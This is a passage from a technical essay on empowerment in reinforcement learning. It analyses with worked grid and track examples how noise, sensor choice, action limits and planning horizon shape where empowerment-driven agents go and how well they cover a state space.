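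The tips, which random actions rarely reach, get slightly more than their share of visits. Salge and colleagues describe a related effect in a method that keeps only the most informative action sequences at each stage. A little noise helps this method because it then favours sequences whose end states are further apart and so overlap less.

### Fixed plans and policies that react

An agent that commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance cannot adjust to random outcomes. It loses nothing by this in a deterministic world, where it already knows what it would see at every step, but it can lose a lot when there is noise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with rewards in which an agent chooses twice between up and down. If it starts with up, it lands at random in one of two states, and it must then go up in one and down in the other to earn 30.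 Either fixed plan that starts with up earns 15 on average, so the best fixed plan starts with down and earns 20. An agent that checks which state it is in before its second choice earns 30 every time.

The effect on empowerment and visits is easiest to see in a long corridor. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and a move fails 20% of the time, leaving it in place. With a horizon of two steps, it can end in five cells. A fixed plan can end in the cell to the right of the start with a probability of at most 0.8, by moving right and then staying. A policy that reacts to the first outcome can stay if the move succeeds and try again if it fails, which raises the probability to 0.96. For a cell two steps away, the maximum is 0.64 for either, because both moves have to succeed.

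| | No failures | Fixed sequences | Policies that react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the start cell | 20% | 35% | 30% |
| Visits to each adjacent cell | 20% | 19% | 25% |
| Visits to each cell two steps away | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Empowerment | 2.32 bits | 1.53 bits | 1.73 bits |

Reacting recovers a quarter of the empowerment that the failures removed, but it makes the visits less uniform. Their entropy is 0.14 bits below the maximum instead of 0.09. Reacting makes the adjacent cells reliable targets but not the outer ones, so the optimum shifts towards the adjacent cells.

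A longer horizon gives the agent time to correct failed moves. With four steps, a policy that reacts to the outcome of each move reaches a cell two steps away with probability 0.97, compared with 0.64 for the best fixed plan. The unreliable cells are then those four steps away, because reaching them requires every move to succeed.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, built a grid in which fixed plans fail much more severely. A narrow corridor leads to an open square whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. A wrong action sends the agent to a trap from which it rarely escapes. A safe action sometimes leaves the agent where it is, so an agent that does not observe its position soon loses track of the colour of its cell.

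For example, if a safe move works nine times in ten, a fixed plan of six moves avoids the trap with probability at most 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, because each of the first five moves must succeed for the next action to be safe. For twenty moves, the upper bound is 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14. An agent that checks which cell it is in before each move can always avoid the trap.

Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact empowerment of fixed sequences of one to six actions in this world. It was low inside the square and fell as the sequences grew longer, so an agent seeking empowered states by this measure would stay in the corridor. Policies that reacted to the outcomes of earlier actions learned to reach different places throughout the square. In a milder grid, where a random push followed 20% of steps, each of 30 learned policies ended in its own small region.

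Salge and colleagues predicted in their 2013 introduction that feedback would make little difference to empowerment in most scenarios while greatly increasing the computation required. The chessboard shows that the standard calculation can rank states in the wrong order, but it is a deliberately difficult case, so it does not refute a claim about most scenarios. The corridor shows a moderate effect with ordinary noise.

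*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) explains that Philippe Capdepuy had already extended the definition of empowerment to agents that react to their observations, by replacing mutual information with directed information. Directed information measures influence in one direction when agent and environment affect each other in turn. Mutual information would be misleading for these agents because their actions depend on what they observe, so it can be positive even when the actions influence nothing.

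### Noise that differs from place to place

For a fixed start state, noise can change how the agent divides its visits among the end states. Noise can also make one start state less empowered than another, which affects where an agent goes if it seeks states with high empowerment.

In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge, Glackin and Polani tested this with two disc-shaped agents on a flat surface. The first agent chose among five turning angles at each of four time steps, which gives 625 sequences, and the outcome was its position and velocity after the last step. The second agent started heading towards it and turned at random, moved in a straight line or stayed in place. They simulated each sequence ten times and estimated the capacity by approximating the relation between actions and outcomes as linear with Gaussian noise.

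Where a collision was possible but not certain, the randomly turning agent substantially reduced the first agent's empowerment. An agent that moved in a straight line or stood still also blocked the way, but reduced empowerment much less. A collision could also raise empowerment, because overlapping discs pushed each other apart and the extra speed let the first agent reach more places.

Salge and colleagues then let the first agent move greedily towards higher empowerment from many starting points. Most trajectories ended in a collision when the other agent moved in a straight line, but only three did when it moved at random. The first agent was avoiding unpredictability, so it avoided collisions only insofar as they were unpredictable. They point out that this result depends on the simulation's physics, since the agent would also avoid predictable collisions if they damaged its motors.

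An agent that seeks empowerment may therefore leave out whole regions that it could easily enter. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, placed agents in a grid with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice, where moves have random results. A shortcut to the largest open area crossed the ice, and a longer route avoided it. The agents could move forward, turn left or turn right, and each ran for 10,000 steps in five separate rounds. One-step empowerment was low on the ice, as expected, and the agent that used it as its only reward avoided both ice and lava. It never died, but it stayed at its start. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions discovered the most states, but it kept returning to the ice to learn outcomes that were random, and often slid into the lava.

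The random outcomes on the ice lower the value of some states, but they cannot be the whole reason the empowerment agent stayed at its start, since a safe route was available. With a horizon of one step, the agent can reach three distinct outcomes in every ordinary cell by stepping forward, turning left or turning right. If it faces a wall, bumping into it leaves the agent as it was, which is still a third outcome. Empowerment is therefore log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits throughout the predictable part of the grid, away from the lava. Once the agent has learned how its actions work at the start, moving elsewhere on safe ground does not increase its empowerment.

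## Choosing what counts as a state

Empowerment treats two end states as different only if the agent's sensors give different readings for them. On the grids so far, the sensor reported exactly which cell the agent was in, so visiting end states uniformly also meant visiting cells uniformly. More generally, Salge and colleagues note in their block-world paper that in a deterministic world the distribution is uniform over the reachable sensor readings. If the sensor reports more or less than the agent's position, the distribution of visits over cells changes.

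For example, suppose an agent on the open grid has a horizon of five steps and a sensor that reports only its column. It can reach 11 columns, so each gets 1/11 of the visits. The leftmost column contains only one reachable cell, so that cell gets 9% of all visits instead of the 1.6% (1/61) it would get if visits were uniform over cells. The middle column contains 11 reachable cells, and the agent can divide that column's 9% among them in any way, even by always visiting the same one.

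Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense about its starting state. An agent on an infinite grid with four moves has 2 bits of one-step empowerment if it knows its coordinates. Salge and colleagues point out that if it has no idea where it is, it cannot predict its next sensor reading from its action, so its empowerment is zero. Every source distribution then attains the maximum, including one that always moves left, so maximising mutual information no longer constrains which states the agent visits.

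### A box on the grid

Klyubin and colleagues tested the effect of a richer sensor by placing a box on their infinite grid and calculating five-step empowerment around it. In one version the box was fixed, and an agent that tried to enter the box's cell stayed where it was. In the other, the agent pushed the box ahead of it. They calculated empowerment in each version with a sensor that reported the box's position and with one that did not. The number of end states in the table is 2 to the power of the empowerment.

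| World | Does the sensor report the box? | Empowerment | End states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | – | 5.93 bits | 61 |
| Fixed box | Yes or no | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 58 to 61 |
| Pushable box | No | 5.93 bits everywhere | 61 |
| Pushable box | Yes | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 61 to about 220 |

The fixed box only removes cells from the reachable set. An agent right next to it loses three cells: the box's own cell and the two furthest cells directly behind it, which are out of range because going around the box takes two extra steps. The optimal source distribution gives each of the other 58 cells 1/58 of the visits. Sensing the box makes no difference because its position never changes.

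A pushable box does not get in the agent's way, so an agent that senses only its own position has the same 61 possible end states wherever it starts, and it visits each of those cells equally often. If it also senses the box, each end state is a combination of the agent's position and the box's, and the optimum makes these combinations equally likely. The agent therefore ends up more often in cells that can occur with many box positions. It can reach a tip of the reachable area by only one action sequence, so a tip occurs with only one box position. Where empowerment is highest, a tip gets about 1/220 of the visits instead of 1/61.

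With a two-step horizon and the box in the cell to the agent's right, the agent can still end in 13 cells, but for three of them the box can be in either of two places. The agent can return to its start after waiting ("stay, stay") or after pushing the box one cell ("right, left"). It can also reach each diagonal neighbour on the box's side by going around the box or by pushing it first. This makes 16 combinations of agent and box positions and raises empowerment from 3.70 bits to exactly 4. The agent ends in each of those three cells 1/8 of the time and in each of the other ten 1/16 of the time. The entropy of its own position falls to 3.63 bits, so sensing the box raises empowerment but makes the visits to cells less even.

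Leaving the box out of the sensor makes the agent visit the cells equally often again, but it doesn't determine how often the agent pushes the box. Under an optimal source distribution for the position-only sensor, the agent can push the box in as few as 2/13 of its plans (15%) or as many as 5/13 (38%). If the sensor also reports the box, the agent pushes it in exactly 5/16 of its plans (31%) under every optimal distribution.

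The effect grows with the number of settings an object has. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent rewarded for empowerment may get stuck flipping a switch with many settings. The same arithmetic applies to a sampling agent. In the five-cell corridor, the agent is in cell 3 with a horizon of two steps. If cell 4 has a dial that one action can turn to any of 100 settings, there are 104 end states, 100 in cell 4 and one in each other cell. The agent therefore ends in cell 4 in 96% of its plans.

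An engineer can avoid this by deciding which readings count, as Salge and colleagues did when they counted only the agent's final location in their block world. If the agent should also practise handling objects, it makes sense to include the objects in the state. In the taxi world of Jung and colleagues, the state includes the passenger, which gives 500 states on 25 cells. Empowerment is higher within two steps of a waiting passenger, because picking the passenger up leads to states that the taxi could not otherwise reach.

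### Why continuous positions give infinite capacity

If positions are real numbers, an error-free sensor can distinguish infinitely many of them, even within a centimetre. An agent that can choose any real-valued action could encode an arbitrarily long message in the digits of its final position. As Salge and colleagues explain, the capacity is then infinite except in degenerate cases, such as a world where actions have no effect.

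A simulator with finitely many actions has a finite capacity, but the result can still be useless. Jung and colleagues note that if every action sequence ends in a distinct state, empowerment everywhere equals its maximum, the logarithm of the number of sequences. The optimal source distribution then chooses all sequences equally often. Suppose a simulated robot moves as on the open grid, except that tiny errors in its steps make each of the 3,125 five-step sequences end at a slightly different point. Its empowerment rises from 5.93 to 11.61 bits, and its optimal behaviour is to act at random. It visits all 3,125 points equally often, but 7% of its plans end very close to its start and only 0.03% end near any given tip.

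Adding noise to the outcome fixes this, because end states much closer together than the noise no longer count as different. Jung and colleagues add a small amount of Gaussian noise to their simulations, which they interpret as the limited resolution of the agent's actions or sensors. Choosing the standard deviation of this noise therefore sets how far apart two end states must be to count as different.

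Noise alone is not enough if the agent can make its actions as large as it likes. If the end state is the action plus noise, and both are Gaussian, the mutual information is

I(A;S') = ½ log₂ (1 + P/N)

where P is the variance of the actions and N that of the noise. It grows without limit if N goes to zero or P goes to infinity. With a standard deviation of 1 metre for the actions and 1 centimetre for the noise, it is 6.64 bits, and each halving of the noise adds about another bit. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* recommends limiting the range or the variance of the actions, and adding noise to observations or actions. A finite value requires both some noise and some limit on where the agent can end.

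If the noise is small and equally wide everywhere, its exact width does not affect which states are most empowered. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on the safe control of mobile robots, shows that such noise subtracts the same amount from every state's empowerment. For noise of width ε, that amount is log₂(ε√(2πe)) ≈ log₂(4.13ε). A straight 10-metre track with 1 centimetre of noise therefore has a capacity of log₂(1000/4.13) = 7.92 bits, equivalent to 242 perfectly distinguishable positions.

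### Limiting the range or the average effort

The distribution of the agent's end positions depends on how its actions are limited. With noise of constant width, H(S'|A,s) is the same for every source distribution, so the agent maximises the entropy of its end position. On a track of fixed length, the distribution with the highest entropy is uniform. If the limit is instead on the average squared size of the actions (their average power, as for a motor with an energy budget), it is Gaussian. The agent then ends within one standard deviation of the centre 68% of the time and beyond two standard deviations 5% of the time. At low noise, uniform visits with the same variance would carry about 0.25 bits less.

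Even with a fixed range, the visits are only approximately uniform. *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems* (Abbott and Machta, 2017) studies an input between 0 and L, with noise of width 1. The optimal inputs form a finite set of points that includes both ends of the range. Their spacing and weights compensate for each other, so the output distribution after noise is almost uniform in the interior. As L grows, the number of points grows like L^(4/3), so a range eight times as long has 16 times as many points, or twice as many per noise width, and the input distribution approaches a continuous uniform one.

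On a track only about three noise widths long, the agent should aim only at the two ends. In a long corridor barely wider than the noise, it should aim along the whole length but keep to the walls. *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel* (2019) proves that the optimal inputs are discrete in one dimension. In several dimensions, they lie on finitely many concentric spheres.

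This matters most if the noise is only an assumption made to keep capacity finite. A precise robot that follows the optimal distribution will then visit only the points it aims at, whereas real noise would scatter it around those points and fill the gaps.

Most practical methods use the limit on power. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) explains that the capacity of a continuous channel is known only in a few special cases. One is the linear Gaussian channel, in which the observations equal a matrix times the actions, plus Gaussian noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) approximates other systems as linear Gaussian channels by keeping only their linear response to small actions. A second matrix selects the components of the state that count, such as position but not velocity. In *A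 Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026), the agent maximises half the logarithm of the determinant of the final state's covariance matrix, a measure of the volume over which its final states spread.

The solution is called water-filling, and it can leave a direction unused. Suppose an action of size 1 moves a robot two noise widths forwards but only half a noise width sideways. If the average squared action size may not exceed 3, the optimal solution allocates all of it to the forward direction, and only noise moves the robot sideways. Sideways actions become useful once the limit exceeds 3.75. With a limit of 10, the solution allocates 6.9 to the forward direction and 3.1 to the sideways one, and the robot's end positions have standard deviations of 5.3 noise widths forwards and 1.3 sideways. The linear approximation also ignores walls, so it will not produce uniform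 visits to a room, however small the noise.

### Visits follow the precision of control

If the width of the noise varies from place to place, the optimum is no longer uniform in metres. Let p(x) be the density of visits at position x on a track, and σ(x) the width of the noise there. When the noise is small, it barely changes the density, so the positions the agent aims at and those it reaches have nearly the same distribution. Subtracting the entropy of the noise from the entropy of the end position gives

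I = −∫ p(x) log₂ (√(2πe) σ(x) p(x)) dx

Now define Z = ∫ dx/σ(x), which is the length of the track measured in noise widths, and the density p*(x) = 1/(Z σ(x)). Replacing σ(x) by 1/(Z p*(x)) turns the formula into

I = log₂ (Z/√(2πe)) − D(p‖p*)

The divergence is zero only if p equals p*, so the optimal density of visits is proportional to 1/σ(x). Tkačik, Callan and Bialek (2007) derived the same rule in *Information capacity of genetic regulatory elements* for a gene whose activity depends on the concentration of a protein.

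Suppose the noise is 1 centimetre in the left half of a 10-metre track and 2 centimetres in the right half. The left half is 500 noise widths long and the right half 250, so the right half gets 1/3 of the visits. The capacity is log₂ (750/4.13) = 7.50 bits. Forcing the agent to visit both halves equally would reduce the mutual information by only 0.085 bits.

On a floor, the noise covers an area, and the density of visits is inversely proportional to that area. If the noise doubles in width along one direction in half the room, that half still gets 1/3 of the visits. If it doubles in both directions, the area quadruples and the share falls to 1/5.

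Statisticians know this density as the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for representing ignorance about a quantity before an experiment. *Optimizing information transmission in optogenetic Wnt signaling* (2025) restates the equivalence and notes that the Jeffreys prior does not depend on how the quantity is labelled. The noise determines the density, so an engineer can write positions in metres or on a logarithmic scale without changing the result, provided the physical noise is the same. But an engineer who adds artificial noise is also choosing the density. Suppose a robot can end anywhere on a line between 1 and 100 metres from a beacon. If the noise has a constant width in metres, the robot ends within 10 metres of the beacon 9% of the time. If the noise is a constant percentage of the distance, it ends there half the time.

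The rule requires the track to be many noise widths long. Tkačik and colleagues point out that the formula for the capacity gives a negative number when Z is less than √(2πe), or about 4.13. They also warn that when a continuous input is divided into bins, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can produce a solution made of spikes, with very different probabilities for neighbouring bins that the real system could not tell apart. For a robot, Abbott and Machta's result predicts spikes in the positions it aims at, so the engineer should check coverage on the positions it actually reaches.

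### Unlimited information in a small region

Capacity depends on distance measured in noise widths, so it can be high even if the agent doesn't travel far. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove an extreme version of this by constructing, for any number K and any radius ε, however small, a world in which K skills lead to K different states inside a ball of radius ε. Each skill reaches its own state in one step and stays there, and the observer sees the agent's state at a random stopping time, as in the definition of discounted occupancy. With probability 1 − γ the agent is still at its start, which reveals nothing about the skill. Otherwise its state identifies the skill, so the mutual information is γ log₂ K.

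With γ = 0.9, a thousand skills inside a ball 1 millimetre across carry 8.97 bits, more than the 5.93 bits from 61 cells on the open grid. With a continuum of skills, the information is infinite even in a ball that small.

Ji and colleagues prove this to show that empowerment need not help an agent adapt to new tasks. If the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two of these skills differ by at most 2γε. They do not present it as a result about coverage, but the construction also shows that empowerment need not lead to coverage, since apart from its start the agent visits only states inside the ball.

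The construction has no noise, and a fixed noise floor wider than the ball would make its skills almost indistinguishable. But in a realistic setting, noise that varies between states can have an effect similar to the construction's. Suppose a robot can either move along the 10-metre track with 1 centimetre of noise or place its gripper along a 10-centimetre shelf with 0.1 millimetres of noise. Both are 1,000 noise widths long, so the optimal source distribution sends the robot to the shelf in half of its plans, although the shelf makes up only 1% of the total length. An engineer who wants the robot to cover each metre equally has to add noise until it is equally wide in both places, or use an objective that rewards distance directly.

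## Turning the plan into behaviour: repeated sampling and seeking empowered states

The optimal source distribution determines where a single plan ends from a given start state. An agent that keeps acting must draw its next plan in the state where the last one ended, and it may be able to reach different states from there. A 3 by 3 grid, with four corners, four edge cells and a centre, is large enough to show the effect. The agent can move in four directions or stay, and if it moves into a wall it stays where it is.

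### Drawing one plan after another

An agent that picks each of its five actions with probability 1/5 visits all nine cells equally often in the long run. It moves from any cell to a given neighbour with probability 1/5, and the reverse move has the same probability, so if all cells have equal shares of its visits, the shares stay equal. Three of the five actions in a corner (staying and bumping into either wall) leave the agent there, but it also enters corners less often than other cells, and the two effects cancel.

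A sampling agent with a horizon of one step instead makes every cell it can end in equally likely. There are three such cells from a corner, four from an edge cell and five from the centre. In a corner, the three actions that leave the agent in place now have a combined probability of 1/3 instead of 3/5, so it is more likely to leave. Its long-run visits to a corner, an edge cell and the centre are in the ratio 3:4:5. On this grid, maximising mutual information at every step gives slightly worse coverage than acting at random.

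The ratio follows from a general rule for deterministic worlds where reachability is symmetric, meaning that if some K-step plan leads from s to s', another leads from s' to s. Suppose the agent carries out each plan to the end before drawing the next, and the observer records only the end states. Let N be the sum of n(s) over all states, and suppose the agent starts a fraction n(s)/N of its plans in each state s. A plan from s ends in any given reachable state s' with probability 1/n(s), so the fraction of all plans that lead from s to s' is

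(n(s)/N) · (1/n(s)) = 1/N

The fraction that lead from s' to s is also 1/N. Plans therefore enter each state as often as they leave it, and the fractions stay the same. If the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, no other set of fractions has this property, so

long-run share of s = n(s)/N = 2^E(s)/N

*Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2008) gives the same formula for a walker that always steps to a randomly chosen neighbour on a graph. The walker's share of time at each node is proportional to the node's number of neighbours. For the sampling agent, a state's neighbours are all the states where one plan from that state can end.

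| Horizon | Reachable cells (corner, edge, centre) | Long-run share per corner | Per edge cell | Centre | Shortfall from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 9.1% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 0.023 bits |
| 2 | 6, 7, 9 | 9.8% | 11.5% | 14.8% | 0.013 bits |
| 3 | 8, 9, 9 | 10.4% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.002 bits |
| 4 | 9, 9, 9 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 0 |

With a horizon of four, the agent can reach every cell from any starting cell, and long-run visits are exactly uniform. The same happens on any grid with a "stay" action once the horizon is as long as the longest trip, but on a 100 by 100 grid the longest trip is 198 steps. Until the horizon is comparable to the size of the grid, lengthening it makes visits to corners rarer relative to visits to interior cells. With a horizon of one on the large grid, a corner gets 60% as many visits as an interior cell. With a horizon of five, the agent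 can reach 61 cells from the interior, 36 from the middle of a wall and only 21 from a corner, so a corner gets 34% as many visits as an interior cell.

Internal walls have a similar effect. In a 10-by-10 maze that Salge and colleagues reproduce from the original work on empowerment, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, corresponding to 11 to 46 reachable cells. A sampling agent would end its plans in the most open cell about four times as often as in the most enclosed one.

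The random agent's perfect long-run score can also be misleading, because the agent spreads out slowly. On open ground, its average squared distance from the start is 4 after five random actions, compared with 10.2 for the sampling agent after one five-step plan. To reach a typical distance of 50 cells, the random agent needs about 3,100 steps and the sampling agent about 1,200. The sampling agent's advantage grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, and when steps are limited, it can easily matter more than the neglected corners.

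### One-way doors

The rule fails if the agent can go somewhere but cannot come back within one plan. Take three rooms, A, B and C, with two-way doors between A and B and between B and C, and a one-way door from C to A. With a horizon of one step and the option to stay, the agent can end in two rooms from A and three from B or C. Under the rule, A, B and C would get 25%, 37.5% and 37.5% of visits, but they actually get 40%, 40% and 20%. B and C have the same empowerment, yet the agent visits B twice as often because it can enter C only from B.

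A pit that the agent can enter but never leave is the extreme case. Its empowerment is zero, but in the long run the agent spends all its time there. If each plan is equally likely to end in the pit or in any of 12 other cells, a sampling agent falls in after 13 plans on average. The optimal source distribution does not make the pit less likely than the other cells, because the pit is also a distinguishable end state.

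Irreversible steps can also be less obvious than a pit. An agent that can push a box but not pull it can never get the box out of a corner. On a walled grid where it can walk around the box, a sampling agent that senses the box will sooner or later push it into a corner. Most combinations of agent and box positions are then permanently out of reach. An engineer who wants long-run coverage from repeated sampling should either check that the agent can undo its actions or reset the world between plans.

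### Cells the agent passes on the way

Even with a horizon of four on the 3 by 3 grid, only the end states are uniformly distributed. Suppose the agent uses the path-counting distribution and the observer looks at it after two steps of each plan. The agent is then in each corner 9.1% of the time, in each edge cell 11.6% and in the centre 16.9%, because many routes between other cells cross the centre and hardly any have to cross a corner. The agent could choose routes along the walls instead, which would lower the centre's share without changing the mutual information.

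One possible fix is to treat the whole path as the outcome. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* defines trajectory empowerment as the maximum of I(A;S₁,…,S_K|s), where S₁ to S_K are the states after each of the K steps. It is never lower than ordinary empowerment, because the intermediate states can only add information about which actions the agent took. In a deterministic world, the maximum is reached when all distinct paths are equally likely, by the same argument as for end states.

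A path-uniform agent still visits some cells more often than others. A path can continue in five ways from the centre but only three from a corner, so more paths run through the centre. In the middle of a long plan, the agent is in each corner with probability 1/16, in each edge cell with probability 1/8 and in the centre with probability 1/4.

Burda and colleagues worked out these shares for graphs in general and called the process a maximal entropy random walk. Let A be a matrix with a 1 for each pair of cells the agent can step between, which here includes each cell paired with itself, and 0 elsewhere. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of A and ψ the matching eigenvector, scaled so that its squared entries sum to 1. The walker steps from cell i to a neighbour j with probability ψⱼ/(λψᵢ), and its long-run share of cell i is ψᵢ². On the 3 by 3 grid, λ is 1 + 2√2 ≈ 3.83, and the entries of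 ψ are 1/4 for a corner, √2/4 for an edge cell and 1/2 for the centre. Squaring them gives the shares above. In a corner, the walker stays 26% of the time and steps to each of the two edge cells 37% of the time.

On larger maps the concentration can become severe. Burda and colleagues took a square grid of 40 by 40 nodes, joined opposite borders so that it had no boundary, and removed between 0.1% and 10% of the links at random. A walker that picks its neighbours with equal probability visits a node with one missing link 3/4 as often as an intact node. The path-uniform walker behaves similarly when very few links are missing, but with more missing links it concentrates in a single, roughly circular region free of defects. The area of this region grows only as the logarithm of the grid's side length, so its share of the map shrinks towards zero as the grid grows. *The various facets of random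 walk entropy* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2010) describes nodes with fewer neighbours than average as repulsive impurities. A robot that maximised trajectory empowerment over very long plans in a building with scattered obstacles would therefore spend nearly all its time in the largest clear space.

### Local variety and global coverage

These agents differ in how they trade two kinds of variety. Let S be the agent's state at a random moment in a long run and S' its next state. Then

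H(S') = H(S'|S) + I(S';S)

H(S') measures coverage of the whole state space. H(S'|S) measures local variety, or how uncertain the next state is once the current one is known. I(S';S) measures how much knowing the current state reduces uncertainty about the next. In a deterministic world, choosing actions to maximise the mutual information between actions and next states maximises H(S'|S) in each state separately, but does not account for I(S';S).

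The table compares four agents on the 3 by 3 grid. The last column gives the one-step empowerment of the cells each agent visits, averaged over visits.

| Agent | H(S') | H(S'∣S) | I(S';S) | Average empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random actions | 3.17 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.85 |
| Sampling agent, horizon 1 | 3.15 | 1.90 | 1.25 | 1.90 |
| Path-uniform agent | 3.00 | 1.94 | 1.06 | 1.98 |
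| Seeking agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.32 |

Coverage falls from each row to the next, while average empowerment rises. The one-step sampling agent makes its next cell as uncertain as possible wherever it is, but the path-uniform agent has more local variety because it spends more time in the centre, where there are more options. Burda and colleagues say that the ordinary walk maximises entropy locally and the path-uniform walk maximises it globally. "Globally" refers to the set of paths, and the path-uniform walk has lower entropy over cells than the ordinary walk.

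An agent can cover its state space well without varying its actions within any state. A robot that follows a fixed closed tour of a 10 by 10 grid visits all 100 cells equally often, so H(S') is 6.64 bits. All of this is I(S';S), since each cell determines the next. The robot takes only one action in each cell, so the mutual information between its action and its next cell, given its current cell, is zero, the lowest possible value. Yet few policies would do better at mapping a floor or collecting data from every cell.

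The two goals coincide when each plan can end in any state. With a horizon of four on the small grid, a plan's final state is independent of its starting state, so I(S';S) is zero and the local term alone reaches 3.17 bits.

### Agents that go where empowerment is high

The seeking agent in the last row instead uses the same calculation to choose where to move, always going to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment. One-step empowerment is 1.58 bits in a corner, 2 bits in an edge cell and 2.32 bits in the centre, so the agent reaches the centre in at most two moves and then stays there.

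A longer horizon doesn't make the empowerment-seeking agent explore. With a horizon of three, the edge cells and the centre have the same empowerment, so the agent's only reason to move is to leave a corner. With a horizon of four, all nine cells have the same empowerment, so it has no reason to move. Empowerment gives no guidance to an agent that can reach every state from every other, a problem Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". The sampling agent, with a horizon of four, visits all nine cells equally often in the long run.

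Mohamed and Rezende mapped five-step empowerment in several grids of at most 400 cells. It was highest in the centre of a large room, at the intersection in a cross-shaped room, and near the doors in a map with two rooms. In another map, the agent needed a key to open a door between two rooms. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then close to the door.

In a large empty room, an agent's coverage depends on how it breaks ties between equally empowered cells. If the room is 20 by 20 cells and the horizon is five, the agent can reach the maximum of 61 cells from any of the 100 cells in the middle 10 by 10 block. It moves away from the walls until it enters this block, then has no preference among the cells there. If it breaks ties at random, it wanders over the block and never returns to the other 300 cells. If it prefers to stay put when tied, it stops at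 the first cell of the block that it reaches. Two implementations of the same objective can therefore differ in coverage by a factor of 100.

### Having options and using them

The sampling agent and the seeking agent both maximise something that authors call empowerment. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, had already distinguished the capacity from the information an agent actually sends. Capdepuy lists three ways to increase empowerment: moving to states with a higher capacity, improving sensors and actuators, and gathering information about the current situation.

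Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the top, from which many routes lead down. An agent that maximises effective empowerment takes those routes, a different one for each skill. Formally, the potential agent maximises the expected value of

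Σ γᵗ E(sₜ), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

so it is a seeking agent that looks beyond the next step. The effective agent maximises the mutual information between a randomly drawn skill and the later state.

On the 3 by 3 grid with a horizon of one, the seeking agent ends up with 2.32 bits of potential empowerment, but its effective empowerment is zero because it always takes the same action. For the sampling agent, the two quantities are equal in every cell it visits and average 1.90 bits. The seeking agent is rewarded for having options even if it never uses them, and it cannot cover the grid without using them.

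Ji and colleagues confirmed the behaviour of the seeking agent in a 5 by 5 grid with four moves and "stay". For each start cell, they generated 500 random rewards, found the best policy for each reward, and ran the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on the resulting set of skills to get a lower bound on potential empowerment. They then used this bound as the reward to train an agent for 200,000 iterations of Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. The trained agent moved to the centre, and the skills that start there together reached all 25 cells. With their discount factor of 0.95, an agent that starts in a corner, takes a shortest route to the centre and stays there has 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of its discounted occupancy in the centre and never enters 20 of the 25 cells.

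A second grid had a hallway with a key at the top and side regions that the agent could enter only with the key. Starting at the bottom of the hallway, the trained agent walked up to the key, picked it up and returned to the middle of the grid. Its preferred state was the central cell with the key in hand, so it had learned something about the world's structure beyond distance. It had no reason to enter the side regions, because the direct route to the middle ran back down the hallway and its reward was highest if it stayed in the middle.

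The third grid, of 8 by 8 cells, had internal walls with a doorway. With a discount factor of 0.5, the random stopping time comes after one step on average, and empowerment was high in the doorway and in the middle of each half. With a factor of 0.95, the average is 19 steps, and the high values were around the doorway. An agent there can quickly get deep into either half, so its choice of skill strongly affects where it ends up. Agents that seek empowered states are therefore good at finding bottlenecks, which can be useful places to start exploring, but they stop once they get there.

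### Staying with a controllable object

Objects can keep an agent in one place more strongly than a central position can. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* compares the agent stuck at its switch to a person hooked on a computer game, since both get immediate, predictable feedback and a large choice of outcomes. In the earlier five-cell corridor with the 100-setting dial in cell 4, now with a horizon of one step, the agent can reach 102 combinations of position and setting from cell 4 and two or three from any other cell. Reachability is symmetric, so by the long-run rule a sampling agent spends 102/112 = 91% of its time at the dial. A seeking agent that reaches the dial never leaves it, because empowerment is 6.67 bits there and at most 1.58 bits elsewhere.

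The same article argues that all information-based rewards have this problem and that changing the agent alone probably can't solve it. It proposes changing the environment instead, so that each action uses energy. When the energy runs low, the agent's movements become unreliable or some actions stop working. This lowers empowerment, so the agent has to leave its toy from time to time and go somewhere to recharge.

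This gives the agent a reason to travel, but only between the toy and the nearest charger. Other agents could also disrupt the habit by competing for the toy or making its behaviour less predictable. According to the article, this can fail too, for example if two agents settle into separate territories, each with its own toy. The agents may even become each other's toys. If one agent replies predictably to messages, the other can gain empowerment by sending random ones, even though the exchange achieves nothing.

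Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity-based rewards, which an agent receives for learning. They never meant empowerment for exploring, so an agent that waits in a doorway holding a key is doing what they intended. Supporters of empowerment can fairly make this reply to much of this criticism.

Mohamed and Rezende list four ways to turn empowerment into behaviour: moving greedily to the best next state, maximising discounted empowerment over the long term, using changes in empowerment as an extra reward while learning another task, and sampling from the source distribution. The first two produce agents that seek empowered states. The extra reward, in its standard form, has little effect on coverage. It multiplies the new state's empowerment by γ and subtracts the old state's, so over a long run the terms cancel except for a constant that depends on the start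 state. The extra reward can therefore speed up learning, but it does not change which behaviour is best.

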